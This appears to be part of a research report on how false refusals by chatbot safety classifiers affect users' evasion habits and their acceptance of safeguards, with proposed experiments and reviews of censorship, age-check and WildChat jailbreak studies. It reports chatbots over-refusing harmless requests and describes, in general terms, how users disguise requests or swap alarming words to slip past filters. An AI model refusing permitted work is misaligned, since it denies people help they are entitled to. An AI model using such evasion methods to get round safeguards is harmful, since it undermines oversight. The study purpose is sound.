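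The study provides little evidence about evasion. The chatbot's stated reason for refusing was a lack of knowledge, and "I couldn't find enough information" is much less insulting than a hint that someone might be a criminal. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to look for a way round a refusal, but participants couldn't rephrase a question or try again because all the replies were written in advance. Refusals were also far more frequent than most people encounter in ordinary use, even in the "rare" condition, where one reply in nine was a refusal.

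### What to record about repeated blocks

A team that reports only its overall false positive rate can't tell whether any of this is happening. It should also track how many blocks each person gets, how close together they come and how much time the person loses to each one.

The team should measure blocks per person across the whole distribution, including the most affected 1% of users, and not only the average. It should count correct and mistaken blocks separately but record both, because people can habituate to either kind and both take up their time. If one person uses several products that share a classifier, the team should combine the counts where privacy rules allow it.

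Ten blocks in one afternoon are probably worse than ten in a month. In one app experiment, students heeded warnings better after a break of a day or more, and in a study of nurses, response times varied with the alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. Neither study shows how long a chatbot user needs to recover from repeated blocks. A development team can record the time since a user's last block and the number of blocks in the current session.

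The team should measure the time lost to each block from when it happens until the user gets a usable answer, including retries and any wait for a review. One person may lose ten seconds, while another may lose an afternoon because the block stopped a long programming task halfway through. If a user leaves, the log can't show how long they spent finding the answer elsewhere. The team should report these cases separately and ask a sample of those users how long they spent, or the most damaging blocks may look like the quickest ones.

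These records can also help to show which process is at work, since each predicts a different pattern.

| Process | What the reaction should depend on | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | How many similar notices the person has seen, and how recently | Vary the notice's appearance |
| Effort | The total time that blocks have cost | Make the official route faster |
| Fatigue | All security demands, including logins and identity checks | Remove a demand unrelated to the filter |
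| Distrust | The share of earlier blocks that the person thinks were wrong | Tell users how often recent blocks were correct |

The team should make each change for a random half of the affected users and compare the two halves. If a faster review reduces disguised requests but a new design for the notice doesn't, effort is the more likely cause. Without such a test, heavy users will skew the results, because they meet more blocks, lose more time and know the product better than other users. The next best option is to compare the same people before and after a change. Anthropic's narrowing of its biology classifier in August 2026 offered a chance to do this, since many biologists suddenly met far fewer blocks while their work stayed much the same.

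## Testing whether evasion skills last and spread

When a developer makes a classifier less strict, biologists who used to disguise their questions may stop because they no longer need to, though they could still know how. To find out whether a false refusal teaches a lasting skill, a researcher has to look at how people who were refused ask about something else weeks later, and compare them with similar people who were not refused.

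### Comparing users on either side of the threshold

A classifier's threshold lets researchers compare users who were blocked with similar users who were not. Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores 0.50 or more. It will block a harmless question that scores 0.51 and allow one that scores 0.49, although the two may differ by only a word. The people who send such questions should be about equally curious and persistent, so if the two groups behave differently later, the block is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

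The researcher would start with each new user's first request that scored near the threshold. Reviewers who know neither the score nor what happened next would remove the harmful requests. The researcher would then follow the remaining users for, say, 60 days and record who disguises a request on an unrelated topic. Only the first version of each later request should count, because someone who disguises a question after a second block may just be reacting to that block rather than using a method they had already learned.

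Suppose that 4% of the users whom the filter allowed later disguise a request, and that a block raises this to 6%. In a simple comparison of two groups, the number of users needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. With shares of 0.04 and 0.06, n is about 1,860.

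The threshold design needs more users than that. Users who score 0.60 probably differ from users who score 0.40 in ways unrelated to the block, so the researcher has to fit a trend line on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the lines there. If the scores are evenly spread and the lines are straight, this takes about four times as many users, or roughly 7,400 on each side.

A rise of two points may also be optimistic. If false refusals lead 1.5% of people to try evasion, as in the invented retry count, and a quarter of them keep the habit, the share of users who later disguise requests would rise only from 4% to about 4.4%. Detecting that would take about 39,000 users a side in the simple comparison and nearly 160,000 a side near a threshold. A large chatbot company could run a test of this size, but outside researchers would need the company's logs.

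### What would spoil the comparison

People who already know the filter could edit a request until it scores just below the threshold. The allowed group would then include some of the most skilled evaders. An unusual cluster of scores just under 0.50 would suggest that this is happening. Using only the first request from each new account reduces the problem, though a new account may belong to an experienced user.

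The groups can also become more alike over time. A virologist whose question scored 0.49 on Monday may well send one that scores 0.51 and is blocked by Friday. The test is then comparing people who were blocked early with people who were blocked slightly later. The comparison will be cleanest among people who seldom ask about sensitive subjects.

The calculation should include people who leave after a block, as a count of retries should. Otherwise, disguise will seem to become more common because only the persistent users remain.

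Good disguises are hard to spot, so if practice makes people better at disguising their requests, reviewers will miss more disguised requests in the blocked group, and the measured effect could shrink as the skill grows. Reading whole conversations helps, because people usually have to make clear what they want at some point to get a useful answer.

Spread between users can also hide the effect. If a blocked biologist tells a colleague who wasn't blocked how to get around the filter, both may disguise their later requests, and the difference between them disappears. A developer could look for this by comparing organisations that, by chance, had different shares of their borderline requests fall just above the threshold. If disguise is more common where that share was higher, even among people who have never been blocked, the method has probably spread.

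Even a clear result would apply only to requests that score near the filter's threshold. The comparison would leave out a pupil whose question about giraffes scores far above the threshold, and that pupil might be much more indignant than someone whose request scored close to it.

### China's Instagram block

The closest natural experiment comes from internet censorship. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. People could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) used the block to study people who had never needed to evade censorship before.

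The researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts with location tags in mainland China. After the block, anyone who posted from there had to be evading it. The block reduced the average number of daily users in the sample from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% carried on. Those who carried on had previously received more likes and comments than those who stopped, which suggests that attachment to the site was a major reason they continued.

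Many of them seem to have gotten a VPN for the purpose. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. People then used their VPNs for other things. New sign-ups from the mainland to Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. About 80% of the newcomers had set their accounts to Chinese, compared with 39% of existing users on the mainland, and most of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. They showed little interest in Hong Kong's politics on their first day, but by the second they were mentioning it about as often as other users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also rose.

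The protests themselves probably don't explain the jump in Twitter use. They had begun three days earlier without causing a similar jump, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People need only want to keep doing something harmless, and they don't have to be angry at the censor or interested in politics. If the claim is right, false refusals have a very similar effect, in which a person with an innocent aim learns to evade a filter and then finds other uses for the skill.

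Some evidence suggests that the effect lasted. Hobbs and Roberts checked when Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017 had joined the site. About three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as earlier sign-up rates would predict. Since sign-ups had reached about six times their usual level, people who joined because of the block were apparently less likely than other newcomers to discuss such a subject later, but there were many of them.

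A VPN transfers unusually well, though. A VPN that works for Instagram also works for Twitter, but a rewording that gets a biology question past a chatbot's filter may not help with a question about malware. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, people can't easily replace what they have lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for evasion. Instagram had no clear substitute in China, but a person whose question is blocked can usually try another chatbot or a search engine, so false refusals probably have a weaker gateway effect.

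### A free tool without a reason to use it

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get a way past the censor without first losing anything. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and set aside 331 who already used censorship-evasion tools. They randomly assigned 963 of the rest to receive a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that took less than a minute to set up. Of the 313 students who received only the tool, nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

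Chen and Yang also encouraged the other 650 to read foreign news for four months. They sent these students newsletters about foreign news sites, then quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. These students went on reading more foreign news after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

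The tool alone changed little because most students had no strong wish to read the sites it let them reach. In 2014, the block itself had given people a reason to get around it. A smaller episode during the experiment is consistent with this. After China blocked The Economist in April 2016, the students who noticed spent significantly more time on the magazine's site.

People can know how to evade a filter without doing it. A chatbot user who learned to disguise requests in June may stop for a year if the filter doesn't block them, then start again when the developer makes it stricter. A researcher who followed this person for 60 days without blocks would conclude that the skill had faded. The researcher should also look at what previously blocked users do after a filter becomes stricter, as Anthropic's did when the company added a cybersecurity classifier at the end of June 2026. If they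 disguise their requests sooner than similar users who had never been blocked, they have remembered some of what they learned.

### Age checks and VPNs

More recent evidence comes from laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. More than 20 US states have passed such laws since January 2023. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) estimated their effects from Google searches. It compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic" version of that state, built from the records of states without such laws, to estimate what would have happened without the law.

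| Searches for | Change three months after the laws passed |
|---|---|
| The main site that checked ages | −51% |
| A large site that did not | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

These percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many people switched sites and how many looked for a VPN. They do show that people reacted in both ways, and switching to a site without checks takes no skill.

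A search for a VPN shows that someone wanted one, but not whether they kept using it. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, found that searches for "VPN" rose by 47% in the week when a state's requirement began and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. The later searches could have come from a steady flow of new people looking for a VPN.

After Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, the number of people using VPN apps each day doubled to around 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to data from Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited in BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). This implies a starting point of about 750,000, so roughly four-fifths of the increase had gone within about four months. Some of the people who stopped using a VPN daily may have kept the app for occasional use, so they would still have had a means of evasion.

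It is unclear how many of the new VPN users were children. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) found no evidence that children were turning to VPNs to get around the checks. If they were not, most of the new users were adults, who were legally entitled to see the material and presumably disliked having to prove it. These adults are the closest equivalent here to harmless chatbot users, since the rule was not meant to keep them out. But 10% of the 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 surveyed by BMG Research in May 2026 said they had got around an age check by changing their apparent location.

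Many people switched to sites without age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) includes traffic estimates for 58 pornography sites. Visits to those that introduced checks in July 2025 fell sharply. Of 17 sites that never introduced them, 10 gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Ofcom mentions two American studies of actual visits that found a similar shift.

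All of these blocks were deliberate. The Chinese government meant to cut off Instagram, and age checks are meant to stop 14-year-olds. People might react differently to a classifier's mistake. They may put up with it for a while because they expect someone to correct it, or they may feel more entitled to get around it because they know they have done nothing wrong. An adult can also pass an age check by proving their age, while someone whose question is wrongly blocked may have no official way to get past the block. We can't tell from these studies whether false positives teach more or less evasion than intended blocks.

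### Do ways of writing to a chatbot last?

A disguise is a way of wording a request, and people's wording turns out to be very stable. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users. They separated what each person asked for from the words around it, such as "please" or "can you", and counted how many distinct kinds of each had appeared after i conversations. For long-term users, the averages closely followed two formulas:

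kinds of task ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450.

After 20 conversations, the average user had asked the chatbot for help with about 14 kinds of task but had phrased the requests in only three or four ways. Most of the variety in wording appeared within about the first five conversations. Users settled on different wordings, so they weren't simply discovering what worked best.

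People also tended to reuse wording from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For each of the 13 expressions that Zhu and colleagues tracked, early users' later rate of use was about 6 to 49 times that of everyone else.

Polite people say "please" both early and late, so their first few conversations may not have caused them to use it later. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline, and the association remained. But whether someone used a word early on doesn't change over time, so it is hard for any such model to separate a habit formed in the first week from a trait the person already had. The researchers say their data can't settle whether the relationship is causal.

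They also found that people can start experimenting again. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became about as varied as a typical beginner's.

Zhu and colleagues did not study refusals or evasion. If disguise behaves like other wording, a false refusal in someone's second conversation should matter more than one in their fiftieth, and the person should carry the disguise from one kind of task to another. A new model would be an occasion to drop it. But disguise may fade faster than politeness, because typing "please" takes almost no effort, while inventing a false context takes more and can make the answer worse. Researchers could use a threshold comparison to test whether early refusals matter more, by analysing blocks in a user's first five conversations separately from later ones.

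### Copied methods

In *WILDCHAT*, which introduced a collection of chatbot logs, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many of the jailbreak prompts in the logs were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. At most 1,297 people used them, equal to about 0.6% of the 204,736 internet addresses in the collection. A prompt's users each sent it about 4 to 19 times on average, depending on the prompt.

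Popularity had little to do with how well a prompt worked. The prompt with the most users, 531, succeeded about 16% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven. The most successful prompt worked 71% of the time and had only 45 users. Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever either of two automated tools flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic, so these rates are approximate. They also date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what would work on a current model.

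We can infer from the exact copying that most of these users didn't invent the method, but we don't know why they looked for it. Some may have gotten a false refusal first. Many probably wanted something the model was meant to withhold, since nearly nine in ten of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual.

Children mostly learn to get around age checks from one another. In the main results of BMG Research's survey, 59% of those who had got around a check said they had learned how from friends or others their own age (the summary gives 50%). About a fifth had worked it out for themselves, and slightly fewer had learned from online videos. By contrast, Chen and Yang found that students passed little of what they learned to their roommates. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer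 a question about it correctly. This result measures the spread of news rather than evasion skills, and the students had less reason to discuss politics than children have to share tricks for getting into a game.

The importance of false refusals depends on how methods spread. Suppose that they directly teach D people a method, and that each person who learns it teaches r others on average. If r is less than 1, the total number who learn it is

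D / (1 − r).

With D = 100 and r = 0.5, the total is 200. Halving the number of false refusals would halve both D and the total. This proportionality ends once someone posts the method on a public forum. Fewer false refusals would then give innocent people less reason to look for the method, but wouldn't affect people who already had a reason. The most widely shared methods may also be the first to stop working, because developers can read public forums and exact copies are easy to recognise.

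### From harmless requests to harmful ones

People with harmful aims use some of the same methods as people with harmless ones. Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022), in *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, studied anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram, who had their own theories of how moderation worked and used coded language, among other tactics, to keep their posts up. TikTok creators with harmless aims have used algospeak in much the same way.

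The resemblance doesn't prove that either group taught the other. Replacing a word is an obvious thing to try against a filter that seems to react to words, so both groups could have thought of it independently. Communities that promoted eating disorders were already changing the spelling of restricted tags between 2011 and 2014, so some harmful users evidently didn't need harmless ones to show them how. To show that false positives had helped misusers, a researcher would have to trace a particular method back to people a filter had wrongly blocked, then find misusers who learned it from them and didn't already know one that worked as well.

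The British survey suggests that a skill that works on an oversensitive filter may not work on a better one. About 39% of the children said they had got around an age check, but most of what they described involved checks that simply take the user's word, and giving a false date of birth doesn't help with a check that requires a passport. Among those who had pretended to be older, 45% had given a false date of birth, while 11% had used a relative's identity details and 6% had altered images or disguised themselves.

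Classifiers could behave similarly. In an invented example, a filter blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more. A harmless question scores 0.55 because of one alarming word, and replacing that word lowers the score by 0.10, so the user gets an answer. The same change lowers a plainly harmful request from 0.90 to 0.80, and the filter still blocks it. The method works nearly every time on false positives and hardly ever on real misuse. But some harmful requests also score 0.55, and the method would get those past the filter. It would help misuse much more if the filter relied so heavily on the alarming word that the 0.90 request scored 0.40 without it.

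A developer can test this privately by collecting the kinds of change that wrongly blocked users made, applying each to a fixed set of harmful requests, and counting how many more get through than without the change. It should repeat the test on the improved filter it plans to introduce. It should also check whether the answers would be useful to someone who wants to cause harm, because a disguise that fools the filter may confuse the model too.

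This would measure how far a particular trick transfers, but not the habit of testing variations, which a person could bring to any filter. None of the studies of chatbot logs has followed wrongly blocked people long enough to show whether they carry the habit to other filters, how long it lasts, or how often someone with worse intentions learns from them.

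## Measuring whether users still accept the safeguard

A biologist who disguises a harmless question may still think that chatbots should refuse to help with weapons. A colleague who thinks the company has no business restricting anyone's questions may avoid disguising hers only because she fears losing her account. In the logs, the first would appear to reject the safeguard and the second to accept it. To find out whether false refusals make users stop seeing a safeguard as legitimate, a developer has to ask users what they believe as well as watch what they do.

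### Legitimacy and its lookalikes

Legitimacy is users' belief that a safeguard has the right to constrain them and deserves to be obeyed. Researchers who study the police use the word similarly. The National Institute of Justice's *Legitimacy and Community Cooperation With Law Enforcement* describes it as feeling obliged to obey or defer to an authority.

Three other attitudes are easy to mistake for acceptance: satisfaction with the service, trust that the safeguard usually blocks the right things, and fear of a ban or other punishment for getting around it. Users can be delighted with a chatbot that answers everything and feel no obligation to it. They can also respect a filter they think is often wrong, as a driver may wait at a red light on an empty road.

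In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler studied why people support the police. They measured legitimacy separately from the risk of being caught, how well the police fight crime and how fairly they distribute their services, then compared these factors. Research on chatbots has rarely separated legitimacy from other attitudes this carefully. For example, the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected after refusals measured satisfaction, so they can't show whether participants thought the chatbot was entitled to refuse.

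### Tyler's theory and its critics

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in 1990 that people who see legal authorities as legitimate "are less likely to break any laws", because they believe they ought to obey regardless of the punishment. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote this as the foundation of the theory. On this view, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, which means that officials treat people with respect, make neutral decisions and let people explain themselves.

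Tyler's *What is procedural justice* lists six criteria for a fair procedure from earlier research by Leventhal: consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. A chatbot can easily fail several of these. A model that refuses a request once and answers it the next time is inconsistent, a false positive is inaccurate, and a block that nobody will review can't be corrected.

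If the theory holds for chatbots, a developer could reduce evasion by making its safeguards fairer, even without making them harder to evade. But in an exchange in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, volume 13 (2017), Nagin and Telep argued that nobody had shown that changing how the police treat people changes what they believe about the police or how they behave. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see them that way tend to report obeying the law.

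The same problem would affect a survey of chatbot users. Someone who already likes the company may describe a block as fair, while someone who dislikes it may call an identical block insulting. Perceived fairness and acceptance would then be correlated even if fairer treatment had no effect on acceptance.

Tyler replied that there was little such research on policing, but that large bodies of work in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep welcomed the agreement about the gap and said the remaining dispute was over how frankly to tell policymakers about it. Their 2020 article adds the deeper objection that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, through family, community and history as well as personal encounters, so one polite officer may not change it much. Chatbot users have had far less time to form a view of a filter,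 so a single encounter could matter more, though many already have opinions about technology companies.

Later evidence is mixed. In a thesis that drew on a randomised trial in Scotland and several experiments, Posch found that procedural justice affects police legitimacy. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* took account of which of the two came first and concluded that, at least among young offenders, it remains unclear whether fair treatment increases legitimacy.

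Using the theory to gain users' acceptance also raises a moral objection. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics which help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. A developer that made its refusals more courteous might raise acceptance without correcting any false positives, and users would then defer to a filter that didn't deserve it.

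### Does one unjust rule weaken respect for others?

The claim about false refusals goes further than Tyler's theory by implying that one bad decision can make people more willing to break other rules. Nadler tested this idea with laws in *Flouting the Law* (2005).

In the first experiment, 98 students read six news stories, three of which described laws or proposed laws on the seizure of property, income tax and searches of rented homes. Half of the students read versions that made the laws seem unjust, while the others read versions that emphasised the benefits. A different experimenter then came in with what seemed to be a separate study and asked how likely the students were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding, parking illegally and copying software. None of the students saw a connection between the two parts.

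Students who had read about unjust laws reported a greater willingness to break unrelated laws. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, so the average student in this group scored higher than about 66% of the group that read about just laws. This difference was barely statistically significant, and when Nadler looked at the offences one at a time, only software copying showed a significant difference. In a pilot test, students gave the "just" laws an average rating of 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the experiment compared unjust laws with fairly neutral ones.

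Nadler's next two experiments measured a decision, because people who say they might steal office supplies don't necessarily steal them. Participants learned about a man who walked away while his friend attacked a young girl, whom the friend then murdered. Some read that the man went to prison for a year, and others that he received no punishment. All the participants then acted as jurors in an unrelated case in which a homeless man had stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. The evidence and the judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so a vote to acquit counted as disobeying the law.

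| Voted to acquit | After no punishment | No earlier story | After a prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43% | 40% | 41% |
| Adults recruited online | 39% | 24% | 16% |

Among 228 students who had seen the story, its outcome made no overall difference. Nadler then divided them by gender and found that women fitted the prediction but men showed the opposite pattern, which Nadler had not expected and couldn't fully explain. The 149 adults in the last experiment, both men and women, behaved as predicted. But neither group that read the story differed significantly from the group that didn't, so the just outcome may have made people more obedient, rather than the unjust one making them less so. The adults' ratings of the defendant's guilt do suggest that injustice had an effect, because those who had read about the unpunished man gave lower ratings than both other groups.

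Acquitting a man who faces life in prison over a shopping trolley is also an unusual kind of lawbreaking because, as Nadler acknowledges, these jurors were apparently trying to do justice and had nothing to gain. The experiments didn't measure how long the effect lasts or rule out that the stories simply put people in a bad mood.

*Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) measured real behaviour. Students read about a doctor on trial for an illegal abortion, then were supposed to return a borrowed pen that the researchers had secretly numbered. Among students with a strong moral belief in legal abortion, 25% kept the pen after reading that the jury convicted the doctor, while none did after an acquittal. These groups were small; the published statistics imply 3 of 12 students and 0 of 28. Among students without that strong belief, 4% kept the pen after a guilty verdict and 15% after an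 acquittal.

In a second study, 106 adults recalled an immoral act by someone else, a frustrating task or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private, knowing that tails would let them earn extra money. In the group that recalled an immoral act, 76% reported tails, significantly more than half. In the other two groups combined, 62% did, and the gap between 76% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

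The pen study gives some reason to doubt that fair procedures will solve the problem. Students who read about a biased trial were not significantly more likely to keep the pen than those who read about a proper one. Mullen and Nadler suggest that fair procedures matter less when an outcome offends people's moral convictions. Most false refusals don't offend moral convictions, and a person whose spreadsheet question triggers a filter is probably just annoyed. But someone who can't get an answer about the massacre of their own relatives may be morally outraged, and an appeals form may not help.

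### The equivalent experiment with a chatbot

To run Nadler's test on false refusals, a researcher could give people a harmless task on an experimental chatbot and randomly assign them to one of four experiences:

- The chatbot answers.
- The chatbot refuses because the request is supposedly dangerous.
- The chatbot fails because of a technical fault.
- The chatbot refuses a different request that its published rules clearly forbid.

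Participants would then move to an apparently separate study with a small rule they could break in private, such as a ban on looking up quiz answers. If they cheated equally after the false refusal and the technical fault, irritation would explain it. If they cheated more after the false refusal than after either the fault or the correct refusal, that would suggest they were responding to injustice.

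The researcher should expect a small effect. For two groups and an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

If the effect is as large as in Nadler's first experiment (d = 0.41), each group needs about 93 people, roughly twice as many as Nadler had. The effect may be smaller, because a blocked question is a milder injustice than a landlord's right to search your home. If d were 0.2, each group would need about 390 people.

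The choice of second rule matters too. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* found in laboratory experiments that seeing someone break one norm made people more likely to break another, especially if the two norms seemed similar. By that logic, a false refusal should affect how someone treats another chatbot's filter more than whether they steal a pen. The experiment could test both by giving half of the participants a second chatbot with different rules.

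Nadler's participants had only read about injustice, not experienced it themselves. A fifth group could therefore read a complaint about another person's false refusal. If reading it weakened respect for filters, a viral post could affect far more people than the block it described. It would also make it harder to compare blocked and unblocked users, because many unblocked users would have read the post.

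### What Reddit users thought of removals

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had just been removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed frustration. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

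The 18% doesn't measure how many users saw Reddit's moderation as legitimate, because someone who doesn't understand a decision may still accept the authority that made it. The survey also didn't measure what the same people thought before the removal. Users who read guidelines may simply be more cooperative. Users who intend to post again may accept the rules, put up with them or plan to get around them next time.

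### What chatbot users complain about

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or lover, so a stricter filter can feel like a change in a relationship. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with a companion chatbot. About a quarter of the posts were mainly about how companies governed the chatbots, including filters, bans and policy changes. The odds that a post belonged to this group rose by 36% a year, a rate that would take a topic from 20% of posts one year to about 25% the next. Openly affectionate posts became less common.

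Many users couldn't tell what the rules were. One asked whether the company had strengthened the filter that month, because scenes it used to allow had started to disappear. Others had paid for a subscription hoping to get back what they had lost, and were disappointed. Several couldn't reach anyone at the company. Some left for another service, usually without giving up companion chatbots. In terms of Leventhal's criteria, these users were complaining about consistency and correctability as much as about the restrictions.

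The trend doesn't show that stricter filters reduced legitimacy. Chang and colleagues didn't compare posts before and after a particular filter change, and about 91% of users posted only once, so the study can't show whether individuals changed their minds. The mix of communities also changed. In 2017 the data came only from a forum for the companion app Replika, but by 2024 it covered 15 forums, including large ones for character.ai. If character.ai's users had always complained more about filters, their arrival would produce a rising trend even if nobody's opinion had changed.

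An older study shows a clearer challenge to a safeguard's authority. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians, who wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. Participants objected that moderation erased minority groups and their perspectives, and they called it censorship. They were disputing whose standards the filter should enforce, so a more accurate classifier that enforced the same standards wouldn't answer their objection.

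The comedians' other answers show why satisfaction should be asked about separately. Most enjoyed writing with the models but thought little of the results, and much of their criticism was that the jokes were bland. Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about censorship and put moderation on the agenda, so the study can't show how often comedians would have raised it unprompted. The models are also long out of date.

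In August 2026, an update to Google's Gemini app led to a new wave of complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes users who said the app now blocked ordinary fiction, and one who said it had treated a question about document formatting as a security risk. The article also cites the app-tracking site MWM, which reported that the app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. This evidence is second-hand, and a star rating measures satisfaction with the whole app. A one-star reviewer may reject Google's right to filter fiction, or may want the same filter with fewer mistakes.

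### Why complaints can't be used as a count

The number of complaints depends on both the number of false blocks and the share of them that people report publicly. In a hypothetical example, a filter wrongly blocks 20,000 requests in June, and users post about 1% of them, which makes 200 complaints. In July the company halves false blocks to 10,000, but a popular thread encourages people to share their experiences and users post about 4%, so complaints double to 400 even though the filter has improved.

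The people who complain also aren't typical users. Users who accepted a block have little to post about, and those who left may not bother. Someone who found a way around the filter has a reason to keep quiet, since a public complaint could draw the company's attention to the method. Readers usually can't see the full conversation either, so they can't tell whether the request was harmless. Complaints are most useful for identifying the kinds of objection users have, which a developer can then ask a representative sample of users about.

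### Rejecting the block but not the rule

Some complaints come from people who say they support the rules but object to how they are applied. In *Gemini 2.5 pro bc this is getting too far*, a post on Google's developer forum about an earlier model, a user who claims to "fully understand and respect" the company's terms objects to blocks on harmless dialogue. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a parent who is "completely on board with protecting minors" describes an interruption during a scene where two characters hug.

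People who want a company to change its filter have an incentive to sound reasonable, so these statements aren't proof of what they believe. But the position is coherent, because a person can agree with a rule and still evade a false refusal that they think misapplies it. They might see the evasion as correcting a mistake, much as Nadler's jurors apparently saw an acquittal. The employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position, working around security measures while still trying to protect information.

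A penetration tester, by contrast, may agree that a block correctly applied the company's policy but still think the policy is wrong. Reducing false positives, as the company defines them, would not help this person.

This matters for misuse because users can lose respect for a filter without wanting to do harm. Nagin and Telep doubt that fairer policing would do much to reduce violence and theft, partly because people still see the laws against them as legitimate, whatever they think of the police. Similarly, a biologist who has come to despise a classifier presumably still opposes biological weapons. The biologist is more likely to stop reporting errors, share workarounds with colleagues and ignore the next block without considering whether it might be right.

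### A plan for measuring acceptance

A developer could ask users to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with a separate statement for each belief.

| Belief | Statement |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | I should respect this safeguard's decisions even when I disagree with them. |
| Authority | The company has a right to limit what its chatbot helps people do. |
| The rule | Chatbots should refuse to help people make biological weapons. |
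| The decision | My most recent block was a correct use of the rules. |
| Procedure | If a block is wrong, I can get it corrected. |
| Accuracy | Most of the requests that this safeguard blocks are dangerous. |
| Satisfaction | I am happy with the help I get from this chatbot. |
| Fear of penalties | I could lose my account if I tried to get around a block. |

Falling scores for legitimacy and authority are the warning sign. A low score for accuracy isn't necessarily a problem, since it may be correct when harmful requests are rare.

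The developer should survey a random sample of new users before their first block, within a day after it, and again a month later. The first survey gives a baseline, and the last shows whether any change in opinion outlasts the annoyance. Answering questions about legitimacy may itself make people think about it, so some users should receive only the later surveys. The invitation shouldn't mention the block, or angry users will be more likely to respond.

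Each survey should also go, on the same schedule, to a comparison group of users whose harmless requests scored just below the classifier's threshold. They would answer every statement except the one about their most recent block. If the standard deviation of users' scores is about 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 390 people in each group in a simple comparison, and about four times as many in a comparison near a threshold. Adjusting for people's early survey answers would cut these numbers by 36% if the correlation between their early and late answers is 0.6.

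A survey of current users can get the effect of false refusals backwards because it misses people who left. Suppose 1,000 people get a false refusal. The 800 who stay rate the safeguard's legitimacy at 5 on average, and the 200 who leave would have rated it at 2. The average for all 1,000 is 4.4, but the survey would find 5. If similar users who weren't blocked averaged 4.8, the false refusals would appear to have raised the rating when they had lowered it. The developer should therefore email people who leave, and report how much the result would change if those who don't reply had very low opinions of the safeguard.

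For both groups, the developer should record when users appeal, honestly clarify their requests, disguise them or leave. None of these actions has a fixed meaning. An appeal suggests that the user still accepts the company's right to decide, but it may just be the quickest way to get an answer. Disguising a request is stronger evidence that the user no longer accepts that right when an appeal would have been equally quick, or when the user also disguises requests that they agree the rules should cover. A user who disguises only harmless requests, and stops once the developer corrects the error, probably still accepts the rule.

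Linking survey answers to logs requires users' consent, and people may not tell a company that they have been evading its safeguards. An independent research group could hold the answers and give the company only averages. The group should ask about clarification and evasion separately, since the British survey of chatbot users combined them. It should also ask why people wanted the refused output, because someone testing the chatbot for fun may never have thought the block was unjust.

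## Setting a filter's threshold when users adapt

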